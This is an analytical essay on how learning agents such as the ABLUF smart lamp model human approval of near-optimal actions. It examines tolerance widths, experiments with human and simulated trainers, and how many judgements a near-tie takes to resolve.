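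But each simulated trainer erred at the same rate for all actions, so the test can't show whether one number is enough to describe a real person's reliability. Take the user from the first table with σ = 1, ignore silence, and count an answer as correct if it approves the favourite or disapproves of any other level. The user is correct 99% of the time at the favourite, 37% one step away, 85% two steps away and 99% three steps away. The user's average accuracy therefore depends on which levels the lamp shows. As the lamp learns and shows more levels next to the favourite, the same user can seem to become less reliable.

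Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating consistency separately for groups of states, which could identify a user who is careless only while talking. The lamp's problem, however, is with particular actions within a state. Their program calculates a figure for each action before averaging them, but it determines which actions are optimal partly from the game's score, and the lamp has no score.

A model from July 2026 drops the single correct action altogether. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, simulated users who label short stretches of a robot's movement as good or bad. Each movement has three measured qualities, such as stable posture, regular gait and energy efficiency. Each user weights them differently to give a score *S* between 0 and 1, and calls the movement good if *S* exceeds a threshold η of 0.5. For some of the noisy labels,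 Kim and colleagues make the threshold gradual:

*P*(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*S* − η))),

where β sets how sharply approval changes near the threshold. With another type of noise, they replace the labels of movements close to the threshold with a value halfway between good and bad.

This is the acceptance threshold in a slightly different mathematical form. Suppose a reader's utilities are 1 for 66%, 0.97 for 55% and 0.5 for 22%, with η = 0.8 and β = 20. The reader approves 66% and 55% at nearly the same rate (98% and 97%), but approves 22% only 0.2% of the time. The distance model can't reproduce this pattern, because with a Gaussian flat enough to match the first two rates (σ of about 5.8), the reader would approve 22% about 78% of the time.

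The value of β strongly affects how much approval depends on quality. Kim and colleagues set it to 1 for labels with this type of noise in the milder of their two noise settings. Because scores run only from 0 to 1, the best possible movement then has a 62% chance of approval and the worst a 38% chance. Approval still depends on quality at this value, but so weakly that the labels resemble guesses.

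A sharp threshold has a different drawback. A user who approves everything above 0.5 gives the same answer to movements scoring 0.6 and 0.95. The learner can still work out which is better by combining labels for many movements, because the simulated score is a weighted average. The boundary between good and bad movements shows how the user weights posture against gait, and those weights determine the ranking above the threshold. Labels for a lamp with one dial give the learner less information. If the user approves every level from 44% to 88%, the learner can guess that the favourite is the midpoint, 66%, but only by assuming that the user's tolerance is the same on both sides.

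These models all assume that a user's feedback doesn't depend on what the agent did before. MacGlashan and colleagues found evidence against that assumption with their virtual dog, and the distance model has no term for such dependence. If a user praises 33% because the lamp has stopped leaving them in the dark, ABLUF treats the praise as a sign that the user's favourite is near 33%.

### Distance, symmetry and a single favourite

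He and colleagues attribute mistaken approvals to small differences between options, but their formula uses the distance between action numbers. The formula matches this explanation only if equal distances correspond to roughly equal gaps in utility. There is a good argument for this near the favourite. If utility changes smoothly with brightness and peaks at the favourite, it is almost flat there, and the loss from a small step grows roughly with the square of the distance. The Gaussian is also nearly flat at its peak.

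The argument weakens further from the peak, and the lamp's scale adds to the problem because one step changes dim light proportionally far more than bright light. Yet in the distance model, a user with σ = 1 approves 11% when they want 22% as often as they approve 99% when they want 88%. Numbering the levels by the logarithm of their light would correct much of this, although darkness would need separate treatment because zero has no logarithm.

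Some actions have no meaningful order. The dog in Loftin and colleagues' task could run up, down, left or right. If a programmer numbered these directions from 1 to 4, the distance model would treat right as closer to left than to up, only because of the numbering. In their own dog task, He and colleagues avoided this problem by having the dog choose among six points along an edge, where neighbouring points are close together.

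They also say that satisfaction should fall by a similar amount when an action moves away from the best one by the same amount. The Gaussian meets this condition if it means that equal distances on either side of the best action lower satisfaction equally, but not if it means that each further step lowers satisfaction by the same amount. For the user with σ = 1 in the first table, the chance of approval falls by 0.35 with the first step, 0.42 with the second and 0.11 with the third.

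People's tolerance for light may not be symmetric. In Copenhagen, people who judged their own earlier setting asked for more light about seven times as often as for less. This suggests that a lamp's model shouldn't assume symmetry, although it doesn't directly measure approval on the two sides of a favourite. Suppose a reader likes 66% best, dislikes anything brighter, and tolerates 55% and 44%. After one approval at each of these three levels, the model's best estimate is their average, 55%. A "bad" rating at 77% then lowers the estimate further, away from the true favourite.

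He and colleagues mention other curves that could replace the Gaussian, including ones based on the Cauchy and logistic distributions. The logistic formula they print wouldn't work, because it rises steadily with the action number and has no peak at the favourite. A correct logistic or Cauchy curve would still be symmetric, like the Gaussian, but it would fall more slowly at long distances, which would make the estimate less sensitive to an accidental approval.

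Because the model assumes a single favourite, it can choose a setting the user has never approved. A user might like a lamp at 33% and at 77% but not in between, perhaps because they read from a screen on some evenings and from paper on others. After one approval of each, with σ = 1, the model's best estimate is 55%. If the user then presses "bad" at 55%, the best estimates become 44% and 66%, which are equally likely, and the user has approved neither. Treating screen and paper as separate states would solve the problem, but the designer would have to know that the distinction mattered.

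ABLUF also uses the same σ in every state. But someone might be particular about light for reading and hardly notice it while talking. A shared σ would be too wide for reading, so the lamp would learn too little from approvals there, and too narrow for talking, so it would learn too much from them.

Even within one state, σ reflects both imprecise perception and willingness to accept less than the best. One user may approve 55% because they can't distinguish it from 66%, and another because they see the difference and don't mind. Both could have the same approval rates, and therefore the same σ, but their repeated answers carry different information. The model treats each answer as independent evidence, which is reasonable if random errors of perception cause the approvals. But a user who finds 55% good enough will approve it every time, so the lamp learns almost nothing new from approvals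 after the first.

Different changes in conditions would also widen σ for each user. Daylight from a window makes neighbouring light levels harder to tell apart, so it would widen σ for the user with imprecise eyesight. In Akashi and Neches's study, a page about a power shortage made people accept dimmer light without affecting what they noticed, so a similar message would widen σ for the tolerant user. If a lamp learned σ on a dark evening, its estimate could therefore be wrong for the first user the next afternoon, and for the second after an appeal to save electricity.

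## What experiments with human trainers found

He and colleagues tested ABLUF on people in two tasks. In one, people trained a virtual dog whose best actions the researchers had set in advance. In the other, people trained the lamp, and only they could say which level they liked best. ABLUF beat the older methods in both tasks. However, an algorithm can outperform others even if its assumptions about people are wrong, so interpreting these results requires knowing how each test worked.

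### Training a dog to catch rats

Forty people trained the dog. Each step began with the dog in the centre of the screen and a rat at one of the four edges. Each edge was one state. The rat ran to one of six points along that edge, and the dog ran to one of the same six. The trainer saw where both ended up, then gave feedback on the dog's choice. Training at an edge ended when the trainer thought the dog was good enough, or after 15 steps.

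The rat favoured one point on each edge. Its chance of running to a point *d* places from that point was proportional to exp(−*d*²/2). The dog's chance of catching the rat from *d* places away was exp(−*d*²/2). The table combines these rules for an edge where the rat favours the third of the six points.

| Dog's distance from the best point | Chance of catching the rat |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71% |
| 1 | 55% |
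| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 7% |

These chances follow the formula 0.71 · exp(−*d*²/4), a Gaussian curve with a width of about 1.4. A trainer who presses "good" after every catch and "bad" after every miss would therefore produce approvals with exactly the shape that ABLUF assumes, even with perfect eyesight and no doubts about what the dog should do. Disapprovals fit less well, because this trainer would punish the best point 29% of the time, whereas the model allows at most 1%.

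Each person trained the dog with three algorithms in random order, without knowing which was which. One was ISABL, by Loftin and colleagues, which assumes that trainers have the same error rate for every wrong action. Another, UCB (upper confidence bound), counts "good" as 1, "bad" as −1 and silence as 0. It picks the action with the highest sum of average feedback and a bonus meant to favour actions it has seldom tried.

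With ABLUF, most trainers were satisfied before the 15-step limit, while the other algorithms needed more steps. The dog also caught more rats per step with ABLUF, and its final choices were closer to the best points. All three advantages were statistically significant (*p* < 0.01).

The result for the final choices is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on when a trainer lost patience. But it mainly shows that ABLUF learns well when approval depends partly on luck. ISABL assumed that people would approve any wrong point 10% of the time, while a trainer who simply rewarded catches would approve the point next to the best one 55% of the time.

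### Learning how much light people want

The lighting task involved no chance. Forty students each did it four times with a Yeelight bulb, once with each method, in random order. Each time, they found a light level for reading, then for watching videos, then for talking.

Three of the methods, ABLUF, ISABL and UCB, learned from the users' marks. The fourth, QUERY, involved no learning, and users pressed numbered buttons to set the light until they found a level they liked.

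Users could take as many steps and as much time as they wanted. When users of a learning algorithm thought the lamp had learned their preference, they stayed under that light for a minute and then took two more steps. They could move on to the next activity if they wanted no change and the lamp kept the level. QUERY users also stayed under their chosen light for a minute before moving on.

He and colleagues counted the steps each method needed. As a measure of discomfort, they also added up how far the light was from the user's favourite at each step, using the formula

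*d* = Σ (*a*ₜ − λ(*s*))²,

where *a*ₜ is the level at step *t*. They left out steps at the end that merely repeated the final level. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Method | Steps per state | Accumulated distance per state |
|---|---|---|
| ABLUF | 5.96 ± 1.50 | 13.33 ± 4.59 |
| QUERY | 7.85 ± 2.32 | 17.75 ± 4.68 |
| ISABL | 8.21 ± 3.37 | 23.22 ± 11.82 |
| UCB | 14.72 ± 3.49 | 40.48 ± 11.09 |

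ABLUF did significantly better than the other three on both measures (*p* < 0.01). Its advantage over QUERY came almost entirely from needing fewer steps. Dividing each algorithm's mean distance by its mean number of steps gives 2.24 for ABLUF and 2.26 for QUERY, so the light was about equally far from the favourite at a typical step.

UCB was a weak baseline. Its standard version tries every option once before it starts to choose, which takes ten steps for a lamp with ten levels. Its standard exploration bonus is √(2 ln *t* / *n*), where *t* is the total number of steps in that state and *n* is the number of times the algorithm has tried the action. The paper prints this formula with *t* and *n* swapped, which gives a larger bonus to levels the algorithm has already tried often. If the program contained the same error, UCB explored badly.

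The distances for UCB are also hard to reconcile with the formula for discomfort. If the lamp shows all ten levels once, the squared distances add up to at least 85, more than twice the reported mean. The unsquared distances total between 25 and 45. Either He and colleagues reported unsquared distances, or their UCB often failed to try every level.

A lamp that tried the ten levels in random order, without repeating any, would reach the user's favourite after 5.5 steps on average, slightly fewer than ABLUF took. This comparison isn't fair, because it assumes that users recognise their favourite as soon as they see it, and real users might reject it at first and come back to it later. But testing this lamp with the same students would have shown how much ABLUF's calculations contributed.

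If users approved only their favourite level and never made mistakes, ISABL would move to another level after each "bad", much like the simple lamp. It actually took 8.21 steps. Some users may have approved a level and then changed their minds, which would keep ISABL at that level until they cancelled the approval. That would support the claim that people approve near-optimal levels. But ISABL may also have tried the levels in an order that reached most people's favourites late.

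ABLUF could also beat ISABL even if nobody approved a near-optimal level, because it is the only one of the three learning algorithms that uses the order of the brightness levels. When a user presses "bad" in total darkness, ABLUF infers that 11% brightness is probably wrong too, while ISABL learns only about darkness. To test whether tolerance for near-optimal levels matters, the researchers would need to compare ABLUF with an algorithm that uses this order but assumes users approve only their favourite level.

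### Letting users set the light themselves

He and colleagues included QUERY to verify their assumption that people are likely to approve suboptimal light levels. They reason that people who could easily tell which level they preferred would set it quickly. Instead, users pressed a button nearly eight times per activity, though the lamp had only ten levels. Users had to compare similar levels, and they also made drastic changes. For example, when the light was too bright, they tended to choose a very dark level and then needed more steps to correct it.

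The students could have searched much faster if they could tell at each level whether they wanted more light, less or no change. By starting near the middle and halving the remaining range each time, they would have found their favourite in at most four presses, and in 2.9 on average. So they either couldn't judge the direction reliably or didn't search efficiently.

Under either explanation, people could still know their preferences. A student may know exactly how bright a page should look but not which of ten buttons on an unfamiliar bulb produces that light. Students could also try the buttons without penalty, and some may have done so out of curiosity. He and colleagues could check how much unfamiliarity mattered, because the order of the methods was random. Students who used QUERY last had already seen the bulb's levels in three other runs, so they should have needed fewer presses than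 students who used it first.

QUERY also measures whether users want to see another level, which is different from whether they approve of the current one. A user who moves from 55% to 66% might have pressed "good" at both. He and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to know how likely a user is to feel comfortable at a level other than their favourite. Their model describes this probability with σ, but the paper doesn't report how often people approved levels at each distance from their favourite.

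The experiment's definition of the favourite makes the problem worse. It treats the level at which a user stopped as the optimal one, because users stopped only when they felt comfortable. Someone who prefers 66% but is content with 55% might stop at 55%, and the experiment would then count 55% as the favourite and ABLUF as correct for finding it.

Stopping early also saves steps. With the simple lamp that tries levels in random order, a user who accepts only their favourite level waits 5.5 steps on average, while a user who accepts any of three levels waits 2.75. Part of ABLUF's advantage over QUERY could therefore come from people accepting a level the lamp offered when they would have kept looking if they had controlled the light themselves.

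The experiment may have produced the data to check this. Each student chose a level for reading four times, once with each method. If the same student often stopped at 55% with ABLUF and 66% with QUERY, that would be fairly direct evidence that people accept near-optimal levels, though the levels a student had just seen could also shift their preference. The paper doesn't compare the students' final levels.

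### Simulated trainers

He and colleagues also ran both tasks with simulated trainers, whose true tolerance width they could set. In most of these tests, the simulated trainers gave approval according to He and colleagues' own model, with σ = 1. The agent had three, six or nine actions in each of four states, or three actions in each of two or six states. It had 15 steps per state.

A comparison with BLUF, a simplified algorithm that keeps σ fixed at 0.1, 1 or 3, tested whether learning σ helped. BLUF with the correct σ did best. ABLUF, which started with a σ of 3 and had to learn the right value, came second, ahead of the BLUF versions with wrong values. In real use nobody knows a trainer's σ beforehand, so the comparison supports learning it.

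ABLUF's estimate of σ was fairly accurate in most settings but poor in two. With two states and three actions, it found the best actions before it had enough feedback to estimate σ, so the error did little harm. With four states and nine actions, it couldn't settle on the best policy in 15 steps per state, which distorted the approval rates it used to estimate σ. That setting most resembles the real lamp, which has ten levels and which the students trained for only about six steps per state. Their estimated tolerance widths would therefore be a poor measure of how tolerant they were.

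In the last test by He and colleagues, the simulated trainers didn't follow the model. Their approval rates for four states and six actions were generated at random, except that the best action had to be the most likely to earn approval and the least likely to earn disapproval. ABLUF still beat ISABL and UCB.

This result is evidence of robustness, as He and colleagues say, but it also weakens the case for their account of human feedback. If ABLUF wins even when approval has no regular relation to distance, its win with 40 students can't show that the students' approval declined with distance.

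They call the random trainers the worst case, but a person can easily be worse. The restriction guarantees that enough feedback will identify the right action. It rules out a trainer who praises mediocre actions because the agent is improving, or one who prefers a brighter level than usual after recently being in bright light.

### How far apart the levels were

The earlier estimate that only the brighter neighbouring levels are hard to tell apart assumed that the bulb's light is proportional to its setting, which may not have been true of the real bulb. Yeelight's control specification gives brightness as a percentage of the maximum, from 1 (the minimum) to 100, so the lamp's 0% level must have been either that minimum or the bulb switched off. In *Yeelight 650*, a thread on the manufacturer's forum, one user reports getting almost every step between 7 and 108 lux from an early Yeelight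 bulb. This is weak evidence, since it is one person's report and the students may have used another model.

Suppose the light rises evenly from 7 lux at the minimum to 108 at the maximum. The table compares this with a bulb whose light is proportional to the setting.

| Change in setting | Increase if light is proportional | Increase if light runs from 7 to 108 lux |
|---|---|---|
| 11% to 22% | 100% | 65% |
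| 55% to 66% | 20% | 18% |
| 88% to 99% | 12.5% | 12% |

The higher minimum makes the dim levels more alike, though still easy to distinguish, and hardly changes the bright ones. Yeelight's specification lets a program switch between levels suddenly or fade from one to the next, and a slow fade may be harder to notice. He and colleagues don't say which the students saw.

They also don't report which levels the students chose, so it is unclear how many mistaken approvals imprecise eyesight could explain.

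### Later data from people who rate and compare

More recent studies have recorded how people judge robots' movements. Most of these studies compare the judgements with the *return*, the total reward a movement earns under a programmer's scoring rule.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, collected ratings from eight people. Seven of them rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, and six rated clips of a one-legged robot hopping. They saw one clip at a time, which is closer to pressing "good" or "bad" than comparing clips is. People chose their own scales, which had between 4 and 12 ratings. They could replay a clip, add a new rating if they saw something worse than anything before, or skip a clip if unsure.

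Participants frequently gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. We would expect this if people judge small differences unreliably, but there are other explanations. The instructions asked raters of the arm to favour slow, controlled movements that stayed near the target, and people may have weighed these qualities differently from the scoring rule. Their standards may also have shifted during the session. Kharyal and colleagues don't describe showing raters the same clip more than once, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the cause was inconsistency or a stable difference in taste.

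They did release every participant's ratings and the clips' returns. A researcher could choose a cut-off on each person's scale, count the ratings above it as "good", and plot the share of good ratings against the return. The result would resemble an approval curve, but the return is only a stand-in for what the rater values. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a study with five volunteers in which, for some comparisons, most people preferred the movement with the lower return, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect.

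Comparison feedback provides better evidence that errors depend on the gap in returns. *CLARIFY* (2025) reports an experiment in which people compared pairs of movements whose returns differed by varying amounts. As the difference grew, people could tell more of the pairs apart, and their choices agreed more often with the returns. We would expect this pattern in comparisons if people's perception is limited, but the experiment does not show whether people call the slightly worse movement good when they see it alone.

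People also seem to have some idea of when they can't tell. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), one person compared 300 pairs of robot movements and couldn't choose in 55 of them. In the other 245, the person's choices matched the returns 97.6% of the time, or in all but about six pairs. If lamp users were as good at recognising when they were unsure, many would press "no feedback" at a doubtful light level, and mistaken approvals would be rarer than He and colleagues expect. But this was only one person, and an obvious tie between two movements may be easier to recognise than doubt about a single light level.

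Outside reinforcement learning, *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) found a similar contrast when people sorted images into classes such as "cloudy" and "obscured". Two people who labelled the same image chose the same class 47% of the time, but their choices were within one class 79% of the time. When the researchers reduced the classes to good or poor, the labels matched a reference labeller's 89% to 93% of the time in every session. A button with only two answers may therefore be quite reliable for images well away from the boundary, though much of the disagreement in this study was between different people.

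Researchers who simulate human feedback still assume that errors depend on the gap. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) adds random errors to simulated ratings, so preferences between similar movements flip more often than preferences between very different ones. The paper justifies this by saying that it "matches our intuition", but warns that the method may underestimate real errors, such as misclicks.

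### An experiment that would measure approval directly

An experimenter would have to measure approval, eyesight and preference separately in the same people to find out why they approve near-optimal light levels. The lamp would suit this well if the room had no daylight and the screen no longer showed the current level. The levels would also need to differ by fixed proportions, such as 10%, 20% and 40% above and below each person's favourite, instead of by fixed steps of the dial.

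The experiment could have four parts.

1. Each person sets the light for reading several times, starting from dim light in half of the trials and bright light in the other half. The average serves as the favourite, and the spread shows how settled it is.
2. The lamp shows the favourite and the six other levels 20 times each in random order. The person presses "good", "bad" or "no feedback" each time.
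3. The lamp shows the favourite and one other level in turn. The person says which is brighter and, in separate trials, which is better for reading.
4. The person sees each level again and says whether they would be willing to read under it for an hour.

The repeated showings in the second part matter because only repeated answers from the same person can reveal whether that person's answers vary. Averages over many people can hide this. Suppose every user has a sharp threshold and always gives the same answer to the same level, but the thresholds differ from person to person. The share of users who approve a level would still decline smoothly with distance, as in the model by He and colleagues.

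Twenty showings would be enough for a rough estimate. In the earlier example, where a user approves their favourite 90% of the time, they would approve an action one step away 55% of the time if σ is 1 and 85% of the time if σ is 3. With 20 answers, the standard error of the 55% rate is about 11 percentage points, so the experimenter could usually tell which σ the user has.

The comparisons need more trials. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) measures the difficulty of a comparison by how far people's choices are from an even split, and warns that an inconclusive result doesn't prove that two options are equally good. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter needs about 30 judgements if people pick the better option 75% of the time, about 200 at 60%, and about 780 at 55%. Thirty comparisons per pair would show which differences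 a person sees clearly, but the experimenter would have to pool many people's answers to study near-ties.

Suppose a user regularly presses "good" at a level 20% below their favourite. The comparisons would then suggest why.

| Which level is brighter? | Which level is better for reading? | Likely reason for the approval |
|---|---|---|
| The user is guessing | The user is guessing | Imprecise eyesight |
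| The user is usually right | Both about equally often | Indifference, or an unclear impression of their own tastes |
| The user is usually right | Usually the favourite | An acceptance threshold below that level |
| The user is usually right | Depends on the light they saw before | A preference that shifts with context |

Comparing people would provide another test. If imprecise eyesight causes most mistaken approvals, people who can detect smaller changes should approve a narrower range of levels. If an acceptance threshold causes them, the range should depend little on eyesight and more closely match the levels people would accept for an hour.

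In these trials the lamp would follow a fixed sequence and learn nothing, so users would have no progress to praise. The experimenter could show a second group the same sequence but tell them the lamp was learning from their answers. If that group pressed "good" more often at the same levels, the difference would measure how much approval people give to encourage or steer a learner.

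## What approval of near-optimal actions does to learning

Twenty answers per level would usually be enough for an experimenter to estimate how tolerant a user is. The lamp may need far more answers to learn which of two neighbouring levels a tolerant user prefers, because the user approves both most of the time.

### How many judgements a near-tie takes

Suppose the lamp shows two levels *n* times each, and the user approves them at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. The difference between the observed rates varies by chance, with a standard error of

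√([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*).

To count as significant at the usual 5% level, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. If it is to do so in 80% of experiments, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 7.85 · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The number of judgements therefore grows as one over the squared difference in approval rates. The table applies this to the user in the earlier example of He and colleagues' model, who has μ₊ = 0.9 and μ₋ = 0.8.

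| Tolerance width σ | Answer counted | Rate at the favourite | Rate one step away | Judgements needed of each level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 90% | 54.6% | 21 |
| 1 | Bad | 0.8% | 32.0% | 18 |
| 3 | Good | 90% | 85.1% | 720 |
| 3 | Bad | 0.8% | 5.1% | 240 |

If the user followed the all-or-nothing model with 10% slips, the approval rates would be 90% and 10%, and two or three judgements of each level would be enough. A tolerant user who judged the light once an evening would need almost four years to give 720 judgements of each level.

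Counting disapprovals seems to cut the number of judgements needed by two thirds when σ is 3, but only because the model assumes that users almost never reject their favourite. If a user rejected the favourite 5% of the time and its neighbour 9.3%, the difference between the rejection rates would be the same as in the last row, but the lamp would need about 560 judgements of each.

Tolerance increases the number of judgements needed so much because the Gaussian curve is nearly flat at its peak. For a small distance *d*, approval falls by about μ₊*d*²/(2σ²). The difference in approval rates therefore varies inversely with σ², and the number of judgements needed to detect it grows roughly with σ⁴. Doubling σ from 3 to 6 raises that number from 720 to about 9,700. Greater distance reduces it just as strongly. With σ = 3, the lamp needs 71 judgements of each level to separate the favourite from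 a level two steps away, and 21 for a level three steps away.

The lamp could reduce the number of judgements it needs by showing levels on either side of the two candidates. To decide between 55% and 66%, it could compare approval of 33% and 88%. If the favourite is 66%, 88% is two steps away and 33% is three. If the favourite is 55%, the distances are reversed. With σ = 3, the user approves the nearer level 72% of the time and the further one 55%, so about 115 judgements of each level are enough. But the user has to sit under light they like less. The method also works only if their tolerance is the same in both directions, and the Copenhagen results give some reason to doubt that it is.

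ABLUF never runs such a test, because it always shows its current best guess. As its guesses improve, it shows more levels close to the favourite, where each answer helps least to distinguish the candidates. Trainers may also be giving fewer answers by then. MacGlashan and colleagues cite several studies in which trainers gave less feedback as training went on, because the agent's behaviour had changed or because they were tired.

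Comparisons run into the same difficulty. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, studied a program that searches for the best setting of *n* dials by asking which of two settings is better. They assume that the answer is right with a probability of at least

½ + min(δ, *m* · *g*^(κ − 1)),

where *g* is the gap and δ and *m* are positive constants. If κ is 1, people do better than chance by at least a fixed margin, however small the gap. If κ is 2, their margin over chance shrinks in proportion to the gap, as in Thurstone's model.

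When κ is 1, the program's loss can fall exponentially with the square root of the number of comparisons. When κ is 2, no program can guarantee that its expected loss after *T* comparisons falls faster than √(*n*/*T*), so halving the loss takes four times as many comparisons. The loss near the best setting grows with the square of the distance from it, so halving the distance takes 16 times as many, the same fourth power as in the approval example. Jamieson and colleagues also show that noisy numerical scores have the same limit, so asking people for marks out of ten wouldn't speed up the search by more than a constant factor.

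Their own algorithm comes within a factor of about *n* of the limit. It repeats each question until the answer reaches a set level of confidence. For 95% confidence, it needs at most about 57 answers if people are right 75% of the time, and at most about 3,100 if they are right 55% of the time. It would repeat a question about an exact tie forever, so it samples several settings at once. If the function curves enough, three equally spaced settings can't all be tied.

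The limit is proved only for a program whose available settings all lie in a region around the best one that shrinks as *T* grows. Such a program can only compare near-optimal settings. This is a fair description of how ABLUF tends to behave, but not of a lamp that contrasts 33% with 88%.

### What a near miss costs

Slow learning often does little harm, because brightness levels that are hard to tell apart from approval tend to differ little in utility. If the lamp chooses 55% once when 66% is slightly better, the user loses only that small difference in utility.

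Finding the better level also loses utility, because the lamp has to keep showing the worse one. Suppose the lamp has settled on the worse of two levels, the user approves both about 85% of the time, and the approval rates differ by the same amount, *g*, as the utilities. The lamp then needs about 2/*g*² judgements of each level, by the formula above. It loses *g* each time it shows the worse level, so the total loss is about 2/*g*. In the table, a loss of 1 is the difference between the best and worst possible light for one use.

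| Gap | Loss over 10,000 uses if the lamp keeps the worse level | Judgements of each level needed to find out | Loss while finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 20,000 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 800 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 50 | 10 |

The two losses are equal at a gap of about 0.014, where the user loses about 140 either way. The lamp should try to learn which action is better only if the gap is larger than that, and the larger the gap, the less the user loses while it learns.

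The break-even gap shrinks as the number of uses grows. A manufacturer choosing one default for a million lamps could reasonably care about a gap that no single owner would notice, and could measure that gap by pooling its customers' answers.

Small losses also add up over many steps. If the gap at each step includes all of the action's later effects, the total shortfall is the sum of the gaps. A robot that loses 0.01 at each of 500 steps ends up 5 short of the best possible total. With a discount factor of 0.99, which makes each step count 1% less than the one before, a loss of 0.01 per step adds up to 1 in the long run.

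Approving near-optimal actions can also waste energy when the user doesn't perceive the difference between the options. Someone with a just noticeable difference of 20% may approve 99% brightness as readily as 88%. If the bulb's power is proportional to its light, the brighter setting uses an eighth more electricity, and the lamp can't learn to avoid it from the user's answers.

The same thing can happen with safety. A delivery robot might tip over once in 1,000 trips on one route and once in 500 on another. A person who watches ten trips on the riskier route has a 98% chance of seeing no accident and will probably approve it as readily as the safer one. The routes look almost equally good, but the difference is large if a fall can injure someone. The small loss from each mistake is therefore a good reason to tolerate near-optimal actions only if the user's approval reflects everything that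 matters.

### How errors reveal the size of a gap

If the user never made mistakes, the lamp could learn from their comparisons that 66% is better than 55% and that 55% is better than darkness, but not by how much. It would need the size of these differences to weigh the user's comfort against the electricity bill.

If errors depend on the gap, their frequency reveals its size. In a common model of comparisons, people choose the better option with probability

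*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−β*g*)),

where β measures how reliable they are. Rearranging gives β*g* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). As Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, citing a proof by Skalse and colleagues, a learner that knows β and all the choice probabilities can therefore work out the difference in value between any two courses of behaviour.

For example, if a reader prefers 66% brightness to 55% brightness in 60% of comparisons, and prefers it to darkness in 99%, then β*g* is 0.41 for the small gap and 4.6 for the large one. The large gap is about 11 times the small one, and the lamp can calculate this ratio without knowing β.

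The estimate depends on the shape of the error curve. If errors are normally distributed, as in Thurstone's model, the same percentages imply that the large gap is about nine times the small one. Large gaps are also hard to measure this way because people almost never get them wrong. If the reader preferred 66% to darkness in 99.9% of comparisons, the ratio would be 17, and the lamp would need hundreds of comparisons to tell 99% from 99.9%. If people made mistakes at a constant rate, as Griffith and colleagues assume, the size of the gap could not be estimated from how often they made them.

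Noise can also help learning from approvals. Suppose a user's acceptance threshold is 0.1 below the utility of their favourite level, and a second level is 0.05 below the favourite. Both levels are above the threshold, so a perfectly consistent user would always approve both. The table uses the earlier threshold model to show how approvals change as the user's impressions become noisier.

| Standard deviation of the user's error | Approval of the favourite | Approval of the level 0.05 short | Judgements needed of each level |
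|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | 99.4% | about 1,300 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 84% | 66 |
| 0.1 | 84% | 69% | 121 |
| 0.3 | 63% | 57% | about 910 |
| 1 | 54% | 52% | about 9,900 |

With very little noise, the user almost never rejects either level, so the lamp can't learn which is better. With a lot of noise, the user's answers are nearly random. The lamp learns fastest with moderate noise, when the worse level sometimes falls below the threshold and the better one rarely does.

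Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, reach a related conclusion about a different kind of uncertainty. In one of their examples, an emergency doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The loss is *c* if the doctor treats a patient who isn't having one, and 1 − *c* if the doctor fails to treat a patient who is. An observer wants to learn *c*, which expresses how the doctor weighs the two mistakes.

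If the evidence puts the probability of a heart attack at *q*, the expected loss is *c*(1 − *q*) from treating and (1 − *c*)*q* from not treating, so the best decision is to treat whenever *q* is at least *c*. An observer can therefore infer from each decision whether *c* lies above or below that patient's *q*. If every case is clear-cut, with *q* equal to 0 or 1, all competent doctors make the same decisions whatever their value of *c*, and Laidlaw and Russell prove that no algorithm can reliably recover *c* from any number of decisions.

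With uncertain cases, the observer can estimate *c* to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, after

ln(2/δ) / (*p*꜀ε)

decisions, where *p*꜀ measures how densely the cases cluster around *c*. If the probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, *p*꜀ is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate *c* to within 0.05 with 95% probability. If only a tenth as many cases fall near the threshold, the observer needs about 740.

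The result shows that an observer learns most from cases close to the point where the decision changes. It doesn't show that erratic answers help, because this doctor, though unsure of the facts, always makes the same decision on the same evidence. Borderline cases arise for the doctor because patients differ. With the lamp, they arise when the user's noisy impression of an acceptable level drops below the threshold, and the lamp could also produce them deliberately by showing levels near the edge of what the user accepts.

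Laidlaw and Russell also allow for doctors who overlook some of the evidence, for example by considering only blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows what the doctor considers, the number of decisions needed hardly changes. Otherwise, the number grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε and depends on how many rules the doctor might be using. In every case, the observer has to know the true probabilities. That is a strong assumption for a hospital and an even stronger one for a lamp, where it would require knowing how the user perceives each level.

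### When the learner misjudges the noise

To interpret an error rate, a learner has to assume how reliable people are. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when this assumption is wrong. They simulated people who gave feedback by demonstrating routes through small grid worlds, comparing routes, or stopping a robot partway. Each colour of cell had a value that the learner didn't know. The parameter β set how reliable the simulated people were, as in the formula for comparisons.

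One version of the learner assumed a β of 1 for everyone. Another estimated β from earlier feedback on four sets of known values, with five answers for each. When the simulated people made many mistakes, the learner that estimated β inferred the unknown values much better than the one that assumed it, and almost as well as one that knew the true β. Assuming the wrong β did much less harm when people were more reliable than the learner assumed.

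Ghosal and colleagues explain this asymmetry as follows. If people always choose the best option, the true values remain among the best explanations of their choices whatever β the learner assumes. A higher β makes the learner more confident in a narrower set of explanations. But if a person makes a mistake, the probability the learner gives that choice under the true values falls exponentially with β. When the chosen option is 0.5 worse than the best one, this probability is at most 61% if β is 1 and at most 0.7% if β is 10. A learner that assumes too high a β may therefore rule out the true values because of one mistake.

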